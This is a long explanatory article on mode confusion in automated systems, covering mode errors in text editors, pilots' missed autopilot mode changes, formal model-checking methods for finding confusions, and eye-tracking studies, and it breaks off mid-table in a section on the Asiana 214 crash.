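# Mode confusion and operators' inaccurate mental models of automated systems

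## Modes, mental models and automation surprises

Mode confusion occurs when the operator of an automated system believes that it is in one mode while it is in another. An operator is anyone who uses or supervises such a system, including a pilot, a driver, a clinician or a chatbot user. For example, a pilot may think the autopilot is following the radio beam to the runway when it is holding a compass heading and the aircraft is drifting off to one side. The term comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. Mode confusion is one of several ways in which an operator's picture of what the system is doing and will do next can be wrong. Researchers first described the problem in text editors and then in airliners, and most of the vocabulary still comes from those two places.

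### Mode errors

A mode is a setting that changes how a system responds to the same input or situation. With Caps Lock on, for example, the A key types a capital instead of a small letter. Someone who types a password without noticing that Caps Lock is on makes a mode error, an action that would be correct in a different mode. Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992), in *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, give other examples, such as trying to fast-forward a tape while the video recorder is in record mode, or turning the ignition key when the engine is already running.

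The name comes from text editors that had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands, so that a letter key either typed a letter or did something to the document. The psychologist Donald Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, describes an experimental editor in which typing the word "edit" in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript, and then destroyed the ability to undo the damage. Norman had gone through roughly 1,000 reported slips, and most of the mode errors in Norman's own collection involved computers. (Not all of them did. One person, who had been dictating into a hand-held microphone for an hour, left the room to ask a question and on returning picked up the telephone handset instead.)

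In such cases the user forms a sensible intention, picks the right keys for it and presses them correctly, but misreads the situation. This makes mode errors hard to classify. *Errors in Human Performance* (Norman, 1980) distinguished mistakes, which are errors in forming an intention, from slips, which are errors in carrying one out, and classed misread situations as mistakes. A year later Norman classed mode errors as slips. They look like slips because they show up as a wrong keypress, but they are caused by a false belief, and later research has mostly been about that belief.

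Larry Tesler, a programmer who joined Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto in 1973, wanted to eliminate modes as far as possible. His paper *A Personal History of Modeless Text Editing and Cut/Copy-Paste* describes three problems with the command languages of the time. Users had to give the verb before its object, so after every "delete" or "move" the system entered a mode in which it waited for the user to specify the object. Letter keys meant different things in different modes. The way out of a mode also varied, so users often asked, "How do I get out of this mode?" Gypsy, the editor that Tesler and Tim Mott finished in early 1975, had users select the text first and then cut or copy it, which made the waiting mode unnecessary. In a 1981 comparison, experienced Gypsy users completed a set of benchmark tasks in two-thirds of the time taken by experienced users of an older editor that relied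 heavily on modes.

Sellen and colleagues point out that even the Apple Macintosh, which people called modeless, still had many modes. A dialog box is a mode, and so is having a file selected, because typing may then rename the file. Machines gain functions while the number of basic actions a person can perform on them stays about the same, so designers end up giving one action several meanings.

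### From using a machine to supervising it

A text editor of that kind does nothing until the user presses a key, whereas cockpit automation could act on its own. By 1980 microprocessors could take over many tasks that pilots had done by hand. Wiener and Curry argued in *Flight-Deck Automation* that, because designers could now automate so many functions, the question was whether they should. Norman observed in the same year that pilots were managing more than they were piloting, and that work in ships and nuclear plants was changing in the same way. In this arrangement, which researchers call supervisory control, the person sets targets, chooses modes and watches while the automation moves the controls.

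Monitoring an automated system takes more knowledge than one might expect. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983, and *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates, that unskilled monitors would not know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over. Supervisors need a good mental model, a working picture of how the system behaves, to predict what it will do.

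Pilots need to predict mode changes because they cannot watch every indicator. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, note that during long quiet stretches of a flight a pilot does not have to monitor the mode displays continuously. The pilot has to know when a change is due and look at the right display then. A pilot with a faulty mental model may therefore miss a change that the display clearly shows.

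Sarter and Woods concluded from pilots' reports and a simulator study that the old idea of mode error was too narrow for these aircraft. The flight management system, a computer that can fly a programmed route from takeoff to landing, gave pilots at least five methods of changing altitude. It could also change modes without any immediate instruction, for instance on reaching a target altitude or to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe configuration. A pilot who has lost track of the mode can therefore go wrong by doing nothing, whereas a word processor user has to act before any harm follows. Sarter and Woods used the term mode awareness for the ability to track and anticipate what the automation does. Mode confusion is, roughly, what happens when that ability fails.

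An indirect mode change is one that the system makes itself, or that follows as a side effect of an input given for another purpose. *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error* (Wiener, 1993) reproduces a pilot's report of one on an approach to Atlanta. The autopilot had locked on to the localizer, the radio beam that marks the line of the runway. Following company procedure, the captain turned a knob to preset a heading in case they had to abandon the landing, but also pushed the knob in slightly, which made the autopilot hold the present heading. The flight mode annunciator (FMA), a strip of text on a pilot's main display that names the active and armed automation modes, changed from localizer tracking to heading hold, but neither pilot noticed. The bar that showed whether the aircraft was on course stayed centred because it now referred to the heading, and the aircraft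 drifted slowly towards the approach path of a parallel runway. The reporting pilot realised what had happened only when the aircraft failed to start down the glide slope, at about the time the controller called.

The effect of an input can also depend on what the automation is doing at that moment. Sarter and Woods partly attribute the 1990 crash of an airliner at Bangalore to this. A pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude set earlier. There, the selection put the aircraft into a descent mode in which the engines went to idle and the automation maintained speed by pitching the nose down. The pilot probably expected no mode change, so did not look for one. The crew noticed the mode change ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

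An automation surprise occurs when an operator discovers that the system has done something unexpected or failed to do something expected. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, stress that the operator's beliefs about the system become wrong before then, often without the operator noticing. Flight crews generally discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour, such as when it flies through an altitude at which it should have levelled off, and hardly ever from the displays. The time left to recover then depends on luck. Woods and Sarter found the risk of surprise greatest when three conditions coincide: the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, the operator's mental model has gaps, and feedback about what the automation is doing and will do is weak.

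Earl Wiener, a researcher at the University of Miami, had heard pilots describe the same trouble. He said the questions most often asked in an automated cockpit were "What is it doing?", "Why is it doing that?" and "What will it do next?" Sarter and Woods added "how in the world did we get into that mode?", which is close to what Tesler's users had been asking about text editors.

*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989), a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines, found that pilots were generally enthusiastic about the new aircraft but had mixed feelings about workload and errors. Wiener suspected that automation removes small errors but makes large blunders more likely. However, he reports that a simulator comparison of a traditional and an automated cockpit from the same aircraft family found no significant difference in how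 severe the crews' errors were. This is evidence against his suspicion about severity, but it leaves open whether the kinds of error differ.

Researchers also disagree about how to explain automation surprises. In *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, Dekker (2019) contrasts an approach that compares an individual's thinking with a norm and one that examines how people and machines together make sense of events. Describing an operator as having a "wrong mental model" can become a way of blaming the operator. Sarter and Woods instead attributed faulty models to designers who had failed to anticipate what their automation would require people to know and who gave operators poor means of learning it.

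### Six things an operator can be wrong about

Knowing which modes a system has is different from knowing which one is active. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (Plum and Shi, 2025), a review of how researchers assess mode awareness in cars, finds that some definitions cover only knowledge of the active mode, while others cover both kinds of knowledge. One group of researchers uses "mode confusion" only for drivers who understand the modes in general but are wrong about the current one. This narrower definition is more useful because operators can be wrong about many things besides the current mode.

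| The operator is wrong about | Example |
|---|---|
| the active mode | A pilot believes the autopilot is following the runway beam while it is holding a heading. |
| the existing functions | A pilot does not know that the aircraft has a function that can push the nose down, such as the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) of the Boeing 737 MAX. |
| who is in control | A driver believes the car is still steering after the steering assistance has switched off. |
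| the running version | A chatbot user believes the usual AI model is answering while software has passed the message to a different one. |
| the meaning of an output | A doctor reads a score as the chance that a patient is ill now, while it estimates the chance of a particular diagnosis being on record later. |
| the system's abilities | A chatbot user believes the chatbot has looked a fact up while it has no means of searching. |

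In the strict sense, mode confusion is only a false belief about which mode is active, though the boundary is not perfectly clear. Steering assistance that can be on or off has two modes, so the driver in the table has confused modes as well as being wrong about who is steering. But a driver can also know which mode is active and still wrongly believe that the car is responsible for watching the road. Swapping a chatbot's model resembles a mode change, but an operator can learn a fixed set of modes and expect them to come back, whereas a new version may replace the old one for good and make what the operator has learned out of date.

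The distinction matters most when fixing the problem. A clearer mode display helps an operator who understands the modes but has lost track of which one is active, but it does very little for an operator who has never heard of the function that just acted.

### Distraction, overreliance and equipment failure

Many accidents with automation do not involve an inaccurate mental model. Suppose a ferry runs onto a sandbank at night with its autopilot in heading mode, which keeps the bow pointing one way while the current may carry the ship sideways. The autopilot also has a track mode, which corrects for the current and keeps the ship on a charted line. The officer on watch had spent the last ten minutes on a radio call about the berth. If the officer believed the autopilot was in track mode, the accident is a case of mode confusion, and the call hardly mattered because the officer saw no need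 to watch for drift. If the officer knew it was in heading mode, the accident is a case of distraction, because the officer knew the ship needed watching and the call got in the way.

Norman illustrates absorbed attention with the Eastern Airlines crash near Miami on 29 December 1972. A landing-gear light failed to come on, and the crew were so preoccupied with finding out why that they neglected to monitor their altitude.

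The two versions of the ferry accident look identical from outside, which makes cases of mode confusion hard to count. Plum and Shi describe a driver who answers a text message while the car steers and controls its speed but still requires the driver to watch the road. The driver may think the car is in a more capable mode, or may know that it isn't and text anyway. People who misunderstand the automation also sometimes do the right thing, by chance or because the display prompted them. Plum and Shi know of no established standard method for measuring mode awareness in driving, and they favour combining several measures over inferring a belief from a single behaviour.

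Overreliance means checking a system too little despite understanding it correctly. For example, the ferry's officer might know that the autopilot is in track mode and that a strong current can overpower it, but skip the position checks because the ship has kept to its line every night for two years. Wiener reports in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* that the new equipment worked as advertised, with high reliability, and that many pilots worried about becoming complacent. These two findings are probably related. If the officer instead believed that no current could overpower track mode, the problem would be an inaccurate mental model of the system's abilities. People often use "overtrust" for both problems, which hides the difference.

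Mode confusion can occur without an equipment failure such as a jammed ferry rudder, and designers have sometimes taken this to mean that the design was not at fault. Woods and Sarter report that when they confronted designers with breakdowns between crews and automation, a common reply was that the system had "performed as designed". The system may well have done so and still misled its users. Some cases involve both equipment failure and mode confusion. A faulty sensor can feed bad data to automation, which then changes mode, as designed, in response to the wrong reading. The trouble continues because the crew still believe the earlier mode is active.

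## Finding mode confusion by comparing two state machines

Mode confusion can be defined exactly if the machine and the operator's mental model are both written as state machines. A state machine is a list of states with rules for which state follows after each input. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a universal remote control with a VCR button. After someone presses it, the Mute button does nothing to the television until they press the TV button. A viewer who believes that Mute always silences the television has a model with one state, but the remote has at least two. If this viewer presses VCR, Play and Mute, they expect silence, but the film's sound continues.

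*An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) turned this kind of comparison into a method. A mapping h assigns each machine state to the state that an operator with a correct mental model would have in mind. The machine and the operator's actual mental model start in matching states and receive the same inputs, which include button presses and outside events such as reaching an altitude. The design permits a confusion if some sequence of inputs takes the machine to a state s and the mental model to a state t, where h(s) ≠ t, because the operator then expects one behaviour and the machine will produce another.

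T usually has fewer states than S, which is fine because a good mental model leaves out whatever the operator doesn't need to predict the machine.

### An aircraft that climbed through its altitude

Rushby and colleagues take their example from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. The example concerns the MD-88's autopilot, whose "pitch mode" determines how the aircraft climbs. In vertical speed mode the aircraft climbs at a rate the pilot sets, in airspeed mode it climbs at whatever rate maintains a chosen airspeed, and in altitude hold it stays level. The pilot can also arm a limit on the climb, so that the aircraft levels off at the altitude set in a window on the control panel. Without the limit, an aircraft in vertical speed or airspeed mode keeps climbing indefinitely.

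A fourth pitch mode, altitude capture, levels the aircraft off smoothly. The autopilot enters it automatically when the aircraft gets close to the set altitude with the limit armed, and disarms the limit at the same moment. From then on, only altitude capture will stop the climb. If the pilot selects a different climb mode before the aircraft is level, nothing will stop the climb at the set altitude.

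In the simulator, a crew levelled off at 2,100 feet after a missed approach and received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 in the window, which armed the limit, and chose vertical speed mode at about 2,000 feet per minute. The captain switched to airspeed mode as the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, and three seconds later the autopilot went into altitude capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute, which put the autopilot back in vertical speed mode. As the aircraft passed through 5,000 feet, the captain remarked, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The limit had armed, but the autopilot had then disarmed it. The captain pressed altitude hold, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. *Altitude Deviations* (Palmer, Hutchins and colleagues, 1993) gives the tolerance for an assigned altitude as 300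 feet. Controllers usually keep aircraft at least 1,000 feet apart.

Rushby and colleagues propose a mental model that a pilot might plausibly use. It has three states: holding altitude, climbing with a limit, and climbing without one. In this model, switching between vertical speed and airspeed changes how the aircraft climbs but not the limit, which stays in force until the aircraft reaches it or the pilot cancels it. The autopilot has four states, because it can be on course to level off either with the limit armed or in altitude capture mode. Both map to "climbing with a limit".

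| Input | Autopilot's pitch mode | Limit armed? | Will the aircraft level off? | Pilot's mental model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | vertical speed | no | no | climbing without a limit |
| pilot arms the limit | vertical speed | yes | yes | climbing with a limit |
| aircraft nears the set altitude | altitude capture | no | yes | climbing with a limit |
| pilot selects vertical speed | vertical speed | no | **no** | climbing with a limit |

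In the third row, the autopilot has already changed in a way the mental model leaves out, but this does no harm yet because the aircraft will still level off. The autopilot and the mental model diverge at the last input. The shortest sequence omits the captain's few seconds in airspeed mode because they don't affect the result.

### Searching every sequence

Once both descriptions exist, a computer can look for such sequences. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, did this for the MD-88 example with Murφ (pronounced "Murphy"), a program from Stanford. The description has three variables: the pitch mode, whether the limit is really armed, and whether the pilot believes there is a limit. Six rules change them. Four stand for the pilot's buttons, one for getting near the set altitude and one for reaching it. Rushby then added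 a condition that should hold in every state:

believed limit = (limit armed OR pitch mode is altitude capture)

Murφ applies the rules in every possible order, keeping track of the combinations it reaches. It stops when it finds a combination that breaks the condition, and prints the inputs that led there, or when it runs out of new combinations. Four pitch modes and two yes-or-no variables give at most 16 combinations, so Murφ took only 0.24 seconds on an ordinary PC of the time to print the sequence in the table.

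The problem is this small because Rushby left out almost everything, including speeds and actual altitudes. His description also allows physically impossible sequences, such as arriving at an altitude before getting near it. He kept it loose deliberately, because if a description that permits too much contains no confusion of this kind, a stricter one won't either. If the search raises a false alarm, the analyst can add detail. Programs of this type routinely handle tens of millions of states, but they need a list of states to start from, which engineers can write for an autopilot but not for a component trained on data.

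A simulator trial uses real test pilots rather than a model of one, but they can fly only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. Rushby sees the search as adding to such trials, not replacing them.

The search's usefulness is clearest in Rushby's attempts to repair the design. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had examined the same autopilot by hand for features that tend to confuse operators, including indirect mode changes. They found the problem and suggested keeping the limit armed until the aircraft enters altitude hold. When Rushby made that change and ran the search again, it found a new confusion. A pilot who pressed altitude hold partway through a climb would now disarm the limit, but the mental model still had it armed. Rushby undid that part of the repair, and the search found a third case. If the pilot presses the arming button a second time to cancel the limit after the autopilot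 has entered altitude capture, the limit disarms but the aircraft levels off anyway. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore that button during altitude capture, and Murφ explored all seven reachable states and reported no errors.

Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals of the autopilot, so it would be unfair to call this their mistake. Still, the manual review missed a side effect in a system with a handful of states, and real autopilots have many more.

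Changes like these are cheapest before anyone has built the system. *Automatic Detection of Interaction Vulnerabilities in an Executable Specification* (Feary, 2007) describes a NASA prototyping tool for designers with little training in human factors, which runs automated checks on a draft design. Rushby also suggests using the search to measure complexity. If even the simplest mental model that accurately tracks a system's behavior needs very many states, the system is probably too complicated for people to operate reliably.

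### Two states behind one display

The comparison so far assumes a pilot who never forgets anything. Rushby relaxed this assumption by adding a rule called "whoops" that can flip the pilot's belief about the limit at any time. The search then found many errors. Rushby next gave the repaired autopilot a light that shows whether the limit is armed, and had the pilot look at it before every action. After that, none of the pilot's actions led to a surprise, even though the pilot could still forget.

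A light like that helps because it distinguishes states that behave differently. Andre and Degani describe a car without one. On a rainy night, Asaf Degani was driving in slow traffic and set the cruise control at 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, drove at about 60 for some ten miles, and forgot about the cruise control. He took an exit ramp that led downhill and then up into a curve at a busy intersection, and lifted his foot to let the car slow down. When the speed fell just below 40, the cruise control took over again. The jolt made him lose control of the car as it entered the intersection, which was luckily empty.

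Two of the cruise control's states look the same to the driver. In the first, the driver has switched the system on but has not set a speed. In the second, the driver has set a speed and is overriding it with the accelerator. In both, the driver's foot controls the speed and the switches are in the same positions, and this car had no indicator to show which state the system was in. If the driver releases the accelerator in the first state, the car keeps slowing down. In the second, it slows to the set speed and holds it.

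This is a different fault from the one in the MD-88. There, the word ALT disappeared from the part of the flight mode annunciator that lists armed modes, but a pilot with the simple mental model, even if he noticed, had no reason to think the change important. The driver of this car, however, could know every state and every rule and still be unable to predict what lifting the pedal would do. Andre and Degani do assume that the driver cannot remember setting the speed, but they do so deliberately, because they think an operator should be able to tell the state from the display without keeping track of past actions.

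A designer can therefore look for any two states that share a display but respond differently to the same input. Some of these pairs are harmless. Degani, Heymann and colleagues argue in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* (2000) that a display has to distinguish two states only if the difference affects the operator's task. The difference did affect the driver's task in the car. An "engaged" light would probably have prevented Degani's surprise, but not that of a driver who didn't know cruise control can resume by itself.

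Software can search for these pairs too. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, checked a specification for a system that a driver operates and found 52 transitions that broke at least one of their rules for keeping the driver informed. They also found 23 violations of a more basic kind, where the specification did not settle what the system should do next, so two manufacturers could follow it and build systems that behave differently. Adding an indicator for each problem would soon fill the dashboard. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013), which analyses the controls of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, explicitly does not recommend a display element for every fact that the operator needs.

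### What the search proves

If the two descriptions are accurate, a sequence like the one in the table proves that the design permits a confusion, and anyone can check the proof line by line. But Rushby says he has no idea whether his description matches the real DC-9 or MD-88 autopilots, because he wrote it to explain the method. The original sequence did occur in a simulator, but the two found during the repairs have appeared only in the analysis.

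The proof doesn't show that any pilot holds this mental model, and the captain in the simulator may not have held it. The captain turned the wheel a tenth of a second after the mode changed, too soon for anyone to have read the display and reacted. *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, a short outline of the incident, describes the pilot looking at the altimeter and the flight mode annunciator and then reaching for the wheel, with the mode changing in between. A pilot who knew exactly how altitude capture worked could have done the same thing.

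The search also doesn't show how often a confusion arises, because it treats a sequence that happens on every flight the same as one that happens once in a decade. Incident reports don't show this either. Palmer and colleagues, who studied pilots' reports of missed altitudes, note that pilots submit them voluntarily, so the reports establish little more than a minimum count for certain kinds of incident.

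A comparison that finds no mismatch rules out confusion only for the mental model that the analyst wrote down. It does not cover an operator who is overloaded or who recalls the wrong model for the situation.

An obvious objection to this method is that real operators' mental models differ and have gaps, so one state machine can't represent them all. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked airline pilots why an aircraft in altitude capture might keep climbing after the pilot had selected a lower altitude. Of 89 pilots, 49% gave only acceptable explanations and 42% gave no acceptable ones. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) concludes that getting an accurate mental model from an operator remains a challenge.

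Rushby and colleagues reply that a designer doesn't need any individual's model. They say it is better to test the design against the generic model that the training manual teaches, since one purpose of a manual is to give people an adequate mental model. I think this reply mostly succeeds when the search finds a fault.

If the automation can still surprise a pilot who has learned exactly what the manual teaches, the manual or the design needs to change, no matter how much other pilots' mental models vary.

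Rushby (2001), in *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods*, applied this test to the autopilot of another widely used airliner, comparing it with two mental models. Suppose the aircraft is climbing to 27,000 feet and enters altitude capture at 25,000. As it passes 26,000, the pilot dials in a new altitude. In the "folk" model, which fits what pilots usually see, the aircraft always goes to the altitude on the dial. In the manual's model, the autopilot returns to vertical speed mode and levels off only if the new altitude is still ahead of the aircraft.

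| New altitude | Autopilot | Folk model | Manual's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,500 feet | climbs and levels off | climbs and levels off | climbs and levels off |
| 25,500 feet | descends and levels off | descends and levels off | **climbs without limit** |
| 24,500 feet | climbs without limit | **descends and levels off** | climbs without limit |

Both models fail, in opposite directions. The autopilot compares the new altitude with the one at which altitude capture began, which the cockpit doesn't display. No mental model based only on displayed information can match the autopilot's behaviour, so better training alone would not solve the problem. In 1989 a crew climbing to 27,000 feet received clearance to descend to 24,000 and dialled in the new altitude, but the aircraft kept climbing slowly. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude when they were at 28,500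 feet. Rushby considers the design flawed and suggests a light that shows whether the aircraft is going to level off.

The reply is less convincing when the search finds nothing, because pilots may not believe what the manual teaches. Analysts can partly address this by testing several models. Rushby (2002) mentions work by Denis Javaux and Peter Polson suggesting that people simplify in predictable ways, dropping the parts of a model that they rarely use. An analyst could apply the same simplifications to the manual's model and run the search on the result. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) learns a state machine of the human from computer simulations of human thinking, then corrects it whenever a joint simulation of person and machine contradicts it. How well such a model represents real operators depends on how closely the simulated thinking resembles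 theirs.

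## Mode changes that pilots do not notice

When the MD-88's autopilot disarmed its altitude limit, a word disappeared from the flight mode annunciator (FMA), so a pilot could have seen the change. But *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) reports that, according to Boeing's researchers, pilots miss 30 to 40 percent of mode changes. Many of these misses are probably harmless, because a pilot who presses a button usually gets the mode they wanted, but others have contributed to accidents.

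### What the annunciator shows

The FMA is a row of abbreviations above the speed, attitude and altitude. On Boeing airliners it has separate fields for engine thrust, direction and vertical path, and a typical airliner has about 25 modes across the three. Engaged modes appear in green. Armed modes, which will take over once some condition is met, appear in white on the line below. When a new mode engages, its abbreviation replaces the old one and a green box surrounds it for about ten seconds. After that, the display still shows the new mode but no longer marks it as new.

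Pilots make many mode changes using buttons and knobs on the mode control panel, but the automation makes others on its own. For example, if a 737-300 pilot requests too steep a climb, the autopilot stops following the requested climb rate and switches to a mode that maintains a safe airspeed.

Some mode changes serve no useful purpose. Rosenkrans quotes a 737 captain whose aircraft hit another aircraft's wake while turning to a new heading. The jolt switched the autopilot to a mode that follows the pilot's movements of the control wheel instead of the dialled heading. Neither pilot noticed, and they ended up about 70 degrees off course. In another report, a DC-9 first officer who was cleaning the autopilot panel with a wet wipe accidentally switched the autopilot out of altitude hold, and the aircraft began to climb. The crew found out when an alert sounded 250 feet above their assigned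 altitude.

The green box looks the same whether or not the pilot asked for the change, so it highlights the many changes pilots already know about as strongly as the few they don't.

### What pilots knew about the modes

Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator, each with an instructor in the other seat. Fourteen of the pilots averaged about 1,000 hours in automated cockpits, and the other six were finishing their training on the 737-300. The experimenters built unusual events into the flight and asked questions during quiet moments, so that the pilots had to apply their knowledge rather than just recite it.

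Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. They did much worse when the experimenters asked, just before takeoff, how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. At that speed the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers automatically, is still pushing them towards takeoff power. If the pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the autothrottle, they move forward again. Sixteen pilots didn't mention disconnecting it. Of the four who did, one thought it was just standard procedure.

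At 64 knots the autothrottle stops moving the levers, and the FMA changes from N1, the takeoff power mode, to THR HOLD. Only five pilots expected to see both indications, and three could not predict any. A pilot who doesn't know which indications to expect will have trouble noticing when the wrong ones appear.

The experimenters also cut the signal for the glideslope, the radio beam that guides the aircraft down to the runway. On the main display the failure showed up only as an absence, because the pointer and the guidance bars vanished. A warning flag did appear, but only on the standby attitude indicator, a separate backup instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to realise, although they were looking directly at the main display. (Sarter and Woods did not time this precisely.)

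Experience helped pilots avoid some errors. Five of the six newer pilots at least once entered a new target and then forgot to engage the mode that would use it, compared with two of the 14 experienced ones. But experience made no major difference to the takeoff question or the glideslope failure, probably because line pilots rarely encounter either. The study didn't track the pilots' eyes, so it couldn't establish how often they failed to look at an annunciation and how often they looked but didn't grasp what it meant.

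### Where 20 pilots looked

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens recorded pilots missing mode changes in a study published in 2007. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the design. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, each flew a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. An experimenter played the other pilot. An eye tracker recorded where the participants looked, and afterwards they took a test of their mental model of the automation. The researchers wanted to know whether monitoring fails because pilots scan their instruments badly or because they don't know what to expect from the system.

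Some events were ordinary, such as a runway change or a new altitude clearance, but they took the automation out of its mode, and the pilot had to restore the mode. For the artificial events, the experimenters falsified the FMA text three times, twice in the vertical field and once in the autothrottle field, and removed the glideslope indication near the end.

The most informative event involved vertical navigation (VNAV), which flies the programmed climb and descent and has several submodes. In VNAV PTH the aircraft starts down automatically at the programmed point, but in VNAV ALT it stays level. The experimenters put the aircraft into VNAV ALT during the cruise. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, report that four of the 20 pilots made sure they had VNAV PTH before the descent point. Of the other 16, nine had looked at the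 words VNAV ALT and done nothing, and seven apparently never looked. Many of those who flew past the descent point were surprised and could not explain why the aircraft had not descended.

Across the study, the pilots watched basic flight parameters, such as speed and altitude, much more than the annunciations, and very few of those who looked at a wrong annunciation corrected it. The falsified text is weaker evidence than the VNAV event, though, because VNAV ALT was a real mode with a real consequence. If the falsified text didn't change how the aircraft flew, a pilot could have seen the wrong word, checked that the aircraft was behaving properly and reasonably carried on.

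A 1995 simulator experiment also used real mode changes. Rosenkrans reports that the researchers induced vertical mode changes the pilots had not commanded, and that 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path. The FMA displayed every change normally.

All of these pilots had to catch the changes more or less alone. Airline cockpits have two pilots, and many airlines require one to announce mode changes aloud so that the other hears them. Björklund and colleagues tracked flight crews' eyes in a 2006 study and found that they relied little on the FMA, especially when they expected no change, and kept track of the autopilot in various other ways. This is a problem for the call-out rule, which is meant to guarantee that somebody has looked at the FMA, because a pilot who hasn't looked has no change to announce.

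### Not looking, not seeing and not working it out

The seven pilots who never looked at VNAV ALT had a different problem from the nine who looked and did nothing. In an intermediate case, a pilot looks at the annunciation but doesn't register that it has changed.

Pilots don't look at the FMA partly because of where it is and what it looks like. Mumaw was concerned that it sits apart from the panel where pilots select modes. A pilot who presses a button on that panel can see the button light up and may take that as confirmation. When the mode changes, the FMA replaces one piece of small text with another.

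Expectation matters at least as much, because pilots tend to look at the FMA only when they expect a mode change. The pilot interviewed in *A Second Interview Excerpt* admits to not always looking. After a clearance to climb, this pilot would sometimes push a knob that needed pulling, wonder thirty seconds later why the aircraft was still level, and only then check the FMA. Pilots who use the FMA this way learn the cause of a surprise too late to prevent it.

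Neglecting the FMA is also fairly reasonable on most flights, because it rarely shows anything unexpected. If it shows the expected mode on 199 of 200 checks, the pilot learns nothing from those 199, and each takes time from instruments that change constantly. If the mode is wrong, the speed or altitude will usually reveal it soon enough. The habit becomes dangerous when the aircraft appears to behave normally until it is too late to act, and ordinary flights do not prepare the pilot for that.

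It is well documented that people can look at something without noticing it. Mumaw and Billman cite an experiment in which people followed one element of a video closely and almost half failed to notice a gorilla walking through. They connect this with the Spanair 5022 accident, where a visual check failed to catch that the flaps were set wrongly for takeoff. The green box on the FMA makes the problem worse because it disappears after ten seconds. A pilot who looks before then sees the change highlighted, but one who looks later sees only a steady green word and has to remember what was there before.

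Pilots may also be distracted by their own thoughts. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which Casner and Schooler had 18 experienced pilots fly an arrival into New York in a 747-400 simulator and periodically asked them what they were thinking about. The pilots sometimes reported thoughts unrelated to the flight.

A pilot who sees the mode label but doesn't work out its consequence has a problem of knowledge. The nine pilots could presumably read "VNAV ALT", but they needed to know, or recall at the right moment, that it meant the aircraft would not descend. Making the text bigger or flashing it for longer would do little for a pilot who didn't know or recall this.

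### What an eye tracker cannot record

The eye-tracking data don't separate these categories cleanly. An eye tracker records where the eyes point, and Mumaw and Billman list several reasons why attention may be somewhere else. A pilot can stare at a display while working out a complicated radio instruction. Pilots can also notice movement at the edge of their vision without looking straight at it. So some of the seven who "never looked" may have noticed something, and some of the nine who looked may not have taken in the words. Even if all nine did, the recording can't show whether a pilot didn't know which submode was active or didn't know what that submode does.

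Many studies report the percentage of time that pilots spend looking at each instrument. This percentage is useful for describing habits, but it doesn't show when pilots look. A pilot who often looks at the FMA may still not look at it after an important mode change.

Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye tracking with other evidence. They regard the right control action as perhaps the gold standard, because a pilot who restores VNAV PTH in time has probably noticed the problem and understood it. What pilots say to each other is also useful evidence. Experimenters can also hide the displays for a moment and ask pilots what they showed, but pilots who expect such questions may start monitoring the displays in order to answer them. Questions asked after the flight depend on memory.

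A study's choice of participants also affects how well its results apply to airline pilots. PsyPost's *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* covers an experiment on whether eye movements can reveal the state of a two-person crew. The 28 participants were mostly officer cadets, with an average age of about 23, and only half had flight experience. All of them worked on four simultaneous tasks in desktop software. The results may help designers of future assistance systems, but they provide little evidence of whether airline pilots read annunciations.

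### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The weather was clear, and the automation worked as designed.

The pilot flying was a captain with 9,684 flight hours, but only 33.5 of them were in airline service on the 777. An experienced 777 captain, flying as an instructor for the first time, was supervising, and a third pilot was observing. The runway's glideslope was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent themselves. According to *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014), they got too high after a controller asked them to keep up their speed until five miles out. They crossed the last checkpoint before the runway 450 feet above its published minimum altitude.

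At about that point the pilot flying set 3,000 feet in the altitude window, as the procedure required in case they had to abandon the landing. Less than a minute later, hoping to descend faster, he selected flight level change (FLCH), a mode that takes the aircraft to the selected altitude. But the aircraft was already below 3,000 feet.

| Step | What the automation did | Was it still controlling airspeed? | What the pilot flying expected |
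|---|---|---|---|
| pilot selects FLCH | raised the nose and added thrust to climb | yes | a faster descent |
| pilot disconnects the autopilot and pulls the thrust levers to idle | autothrottle changed to HOLD | **no** | autothrottle would go back to holding the speed |
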